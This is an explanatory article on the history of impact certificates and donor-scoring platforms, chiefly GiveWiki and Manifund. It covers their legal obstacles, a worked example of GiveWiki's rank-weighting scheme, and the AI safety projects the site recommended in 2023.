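Alexander was almost certainly describing this contest when he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a team was already rewarding good forum posts. He thought such a scheme without investors would at best encourage a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway.

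The results support his view. In her review, *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*, Drescher counted 20 valid entries, of which only three were new, though the team had expected 40% to be. The review lists nine winning articles, so at least six of the winners already existed. Their subjects ranged from preventing newborn deaths to a shortage of factories for plant-based meat.

To set prices, the judges averaged their ratings and estimated what it would cost to find and pay someone to write an equally good article. They valued the winning articles at about $50,000 in total and offered to buy 20% of each, because that would roughly use up the budget. Most authors accepted, and one negotiated a higher price. The team and Manifold's Austin Chen each took half of the shares. The judges excluded one article because Drescher leaned towards thinking it slightly harmful.

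Drescher concluded that the market needed seed investors. Authors who have already finished their work lose nothing by entering a contest, but founders who sell shares cheaply before they start probably need the money. The inference is reasonable, but the contest couldn't test it. The team's next product had no investors either.

### Why nobody could make a profit

Alexander's lawyer had advised him that impact certificates were unregistered securities. In the United States, a market could probably sell them legally if it admitted only accredited investors (roughly, people who earn more than $200,000 a year). Buyers wouldn't get a tax deduction.

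Drescher described further obstacles in the April 2023 FAQ. Even introducing accredited investors to each other could break the rules for broker-dealers, the firms that arrange trades in securities. Legal advice on an American market could easily cost more than $100,000 and still end in failure. The team also found no experts on trades between investors in different countries.

To issue a certificate, founders had to describe their plans and contributors in detail and promise never to issue an overlapping one. Few wanted to do this without a strong promise of funding, and the team had hardly any funders. Certificates would also have been hard to resell. Drescher expected most projects to need $10,000–100,000 to get started, and even the most successful to rarely be worth more than $1–10 million, which is too little to support a busy market in any one project's shares.

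So the team dropped certificates and allowed no trade in anything that users could turn into dollars. Drescher now modeled the platform on AngelList, a site where inexperienced start-up investors can follow experienced ones. The team used scores instead of prices. If newcomers mostly use prices to learn what well-informed people think, scores can serve the same purpose without the legal trouble.

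But in a market, people who are right also make money. Donors on the new platform could only hope that a large funder would someday offer prizes to those at the top of the ranking. Drescher wanted people to eventually make a living from such prizes, but acknowledged that this wasn't possible yet.

She planned to bring money back in two stages. Once the site had more than 100 active users a month, top donors would receive impact credits, a play currency they could use to help evaluate projects. Later, with the approval of the American commodities regulator, people could sell the credits for dollars. The site was still at the scoring stage in October 2023, and there is no sign that it got any further.

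### How GiveWiki ranked projects

The team called the new product AI Safety Impact Markets and renamed it GiveWiki by late October 2023. It produced recommendations in five steps:

1. A donor registered a past donation with its date and amount. The charity could veto a false entry.
2. The site divided the credit for each project among its donors, giving more to those who had donated earlier or donated more.
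3. Once the project had produced something, evaluators scored it.
4. The site multiplied each donor's share of the credit by the project's score, then added up the results across projects. This was the donor score.
5. The site ranked the donors and used their ranks to weight all their donations. Projects gained support from highly ranked donors, with early and large donations again counting for more.

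The platform judged how early a donor was by the order of donations, so it made no difference whether the second donor gave a day or a year after the first. The first donor has to find a charity without endorsements from respected donors, which make it easy for others to follow. The bonus also gave donors a reason to go first instead of waiting for somebody else to pay, which hurts charities.

Drescher's talk, *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, illustrates this with two imaginary projects. Evaluators give Antiviral Algae a score of 200 and Rainwater Refinement a score of 100. The talk doesn't give exact shares of the credit, so the ones below are made up, but they lead to the same top two donors:

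| Donor | Project score | Share of credit | Donor score | Rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, who gave most to Algae | 200 | 45% | 90 | 1 | 6 |
| Alex, who gave first to Algae | 200 | 35% | 70 | 2 | 5 |
| River, who gave most to Rainwater | 100 | 45% | 45 | 3 | 4 |
| Avery, who gave second to Algae | 200 | 20% | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| Ryan, who gave first to Rainwater | 100 | 35% | 35 | 5 | 2 |
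| Rowan, who gave second to Rainwater | 100 | 20% | 20 | 6 | 1 |

The weights go up by one with each rank, however large the gap between the donors' scores. Suppose Ash and Avery now support one new project, Ryan and Rowan support another, and evaluators haven't yet looked at either. If the donations are alike in size and timing, the first project has a combined weight of 9 and the second has 3, so the site recommends the first more strongly.

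Weighting donors by rank rather than by score kept a donor with an enormous score from outweighing everyone else. Among 92 ranked donors, the top one would have a weight of 92 and the next 91. The site also ignored any project for which a single donor supplied more than 90% of the influence, until other donors registered donations to it.

The system's first step had a weakness, because donors could import their whole giving history and choose what to enter, leaving out their failures. Investors lose money on their failures whether or not they mention them. The team planned to eventually limit imports to the previous month, but at this stage it badly needed the data.

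### Budgets of $250,000, then $600,000

In May 2023 Drescher published *Play Regrantor*, a call for "project scouts" to move up to $250,000 to their favourite projects. Scouts could try to influence donors by registering good donations of their own, but they got no budget. The donors had filled in a form giving their names and yearly donation budgets, which came to about $200,000 and were not binding. Greg Colbourn had firmly committed the other $50,000, but only to projects for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence.

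The donors' stated budgets grew from $391,000 (38 donors) in Drescher's talk to $614,401 (some 50 donors) in her call of 28 October, *Regrant up to $600,000 to AI safety projects with GiveWiki*, and to $700,000 by November. In the October call, Drescher told prospective scouts that they would probably move less than 10% of the money, or at most about $61,000. Only 14 users wanted to act as scouts.

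None of these announcements reports how much money people donated because of GiveWiki. When donors registered a donation, the site asked them who had recommended the project, so the team had a way to find out. The published totals measure interest in receiving recommendations. Donors could express that interest by filling in a one-minute form, and they didn't have to follow any of the recommendations.

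### The 2023 recommendations

The site's third round of evaluations was its most ambitious. In *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023*, Drescher (2023) judged the round's success partly by whether she had recruited enough people. She signed up ten outside evaluators, though some turned out not to have time. The evaluators were to score individual outputs, such as papers and podcast episodes, and to divide 1,000 imaginary credits among whole projects according to impact.

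The first part failed because there were too many outputs. Only ten received more than one evaluation, and only two received more than two. The team therefore relied on the credits. After averaging and scaling, the AI safety research organisation FAR AI came first with 1,768 credits, followed by AI Safety Events with 1,457 and a third project with 842.

Evaluators were instructed to ignore a project's cost, to consider whether someone else would have done the work anyway, and not to reward a bad plan for getting lucky. The team's earlier rules against harmful gambles had required the last of these. Ignoring costs makes some sense for scoring donors, because people who gave to an overpriced project had already wasted money they could have used elsewhere. But it makes the credits a poor guide to where the next dollar should go.

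The site based its recommendations on donors' support, and they could differ greatly from the credits ranking. AI Safety Events was second on credits but missed the top recommendations because the site had too little data on the project's donors. The Alignment Research Center was not among the 21 projects in the credits ranking, but its support score of 212 was one point below the maximum, which FAR AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance shared.

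A forum reader asked what the ranking meant and how it should change their views. Drescher advised against focusing on the credits and described the ranking as a measure of endorsement, weighted by the endorsers' track records. The reader then asked whether the evaluation had found FAR AI and AI Safety Events similarly impactful over the past year. Drescher said yes, except that the events dated from 2022.

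In December Drescher published the final list, *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season*. The top three were FAR AI, the Simon Institute and the Alignment Research Center. But the top 22 projects all scored between 186 and 213, and Drescher thought the tenth was probably hardly worse than the first. Scores dropped sharply after the 22nd, and when a reader asked why, she said the cause was the rule about donors with more than 90% of the influence.

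The site now covered 220 donors and 88 projects, but only 36 donors had entered their own records or sent them to Drescher. The team had imported the other donors' records, mostly from public lists of grants. Drescher said the full ranking contained 92 "users" with positive scores. The top three were the investor Jaan Tallinn, the foundation Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, which had shut down and so was not using the site. The 36 donors are a better measure of active participation, though some of them may only have sent Drescher a list.

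The imports also undermined the site's purpose. GiveWiki was supposed to find small projects that large funders had missed, but Drescher acknowledged that grants from professional funds heavily influenced the top three. Anyone who followed those recommendations was mostly copying the large funders. She suggested three less conventional choices: Pour Demain, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk, where she had once worked. All three had reached scores of 209 with little or no help from professional effective altruism grantmakers.

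### Certificates or credits?

By 2023 several other groups were paying for impact after the fact, and Drescher compared them by what they traded. Certificates, which she called "patents on impact", each cover a single project, so no two are alike. Impact credits would be interchangeable, like carbon credits. Evaluators would award credits to successful projects, and a government could place a standing order for as many as it wanted at a given price.

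David Dalrymple invented hypercerts, certificates with a standard form that records what someone did, when, with whom, and which rights a buyer gets. By September 2023, tens of thousands were in circulation, held at about 20,000 blockchain addresses. Manifund used a simpler form with a title, a subtitle and a description. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, paid people for work that had already helped its ecosystem. As far as Drescher knew, this involved no investors and nothing to trade.

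Credits would have had two advantages over all of these. Buyers and sellers from every project would trade in one large market, and Drescher hoped that regulators would treat the credits as a commodity, like gold, so that sellers wouldn't have to register each project as a security. The difficulty is deciding how many credits each project deserves. Certificate buyers can each judge a research paper or a conference for themselves, but a credit market needs evaluators to put both on one scale. GiveWiki's evaluators struggled to do this even within AI safety. One estimated that a single social event had been about 300 times as valuable as the video Drescher used for calibration.

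The team's integration with hypercerts was modest. Its certificates followed the hypercert standard in letting sellers choose which rights to attach, and the team wanted to be compatible with the system Dalrymple and Protocol Labs were building. There is no sign that anybody moved a certificate between the two systems, and the team had no new certificates after it switched to scores.

### The ACX and Manifund trials

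Manifund, meanwhile, tried the version with investors. Its first trial, in 2023, had 18 forecasting projects and five judges, and Alexander promised at least $20,000 for successful projects. According to *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund's founders built the site in under two weeks and then had nothing to do for six months while the projects ran. During the wait, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested that they organise regranting. They found a donor in mid-2023, and regranting soon became a much larger part of their work than impact markets.

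After the first round, Manifund wanted to evaluate projects more often and to let people invest without being accredited. The 2024 ACX round let unaccredited people invest by keeping all the money charitable. As *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* explains, someone who invested $100 in a project that later won twice its original valuation would get $200 to donate to any charity, but couldn't withdraw it. Four philanthropic funders had expressed interest in buying results. In Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*, the organisers also looked for buyers outside the usual effective altruism causes, in fields like biology and social science.

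Manifund had thus reached much the same compromise as GiveWiki, and neither could attract people who wanted a private profit. Manifund's investors won money for their favourite charities, while GiveWiki's donors gained only influence over other people's giving.

Manifund's history gives no separate result for the 2024 round. It says the overall plan to prove impact markets through small trials "didn't pan out" because people with an angel investor's skill are scarce, coordination takes a lot of work, and a small market isn't worth the complication. When Manifund's founder proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a 2026 conference, nobody signed up, even though the speakers included Christiano and Alexander. ACX Grants continued into 2025.

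Manifund still considers impact markets the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, and in 2026 it was planning demonstrations with pretend money. *When you donate can matter more than where* gives an example of how early donations might be valued in hindsight. Timaeus, an AI safety group, raised $599,700 in 2023. If it deserves 20% of the credit for the $160 million that a later organisation, Resolution, raised in 2026, its early backers would have earned a 53-fold return. Manifund's $143,000 in grants would have been worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total. The 20% is a guess, and the calculation uses money raised as a measure of impact. It also starts from a known success, so it is weak evidence of how well an investor would have done across a whole set of projects.

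### The end of GiveWiki

GiveWiki published its last recommendations on 7 December 2023. At that point, the team planned to require projects to keep their fundraising goals up to date to appear in the ranking from the next year. Drescher's list of forum posts then has a 20-month gap, and none of the later posts are about the platform. In an older version of her profile, Drescher calls herself a cofounder of GiveWiki and asks for funding for GoodX, but by 2026 she described that work as past. The team doesn't seem to have announced a closure, so the website may have stayed online for some time after the recommendations stopped.

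The team didn't give a reason either, but the most likely one is a lack of money. In the October 2023 call, Drescher was seeking investment in "our public benefit corporation GoodX", which suggests that the company did use that name. The company expected to earn fees from credit buyers, from projects registering their impact and from outside evaluators seeking accreditation. Most of that income depended on credits that people could sell for dollars, and the company couldn't afford the legal work to create them.
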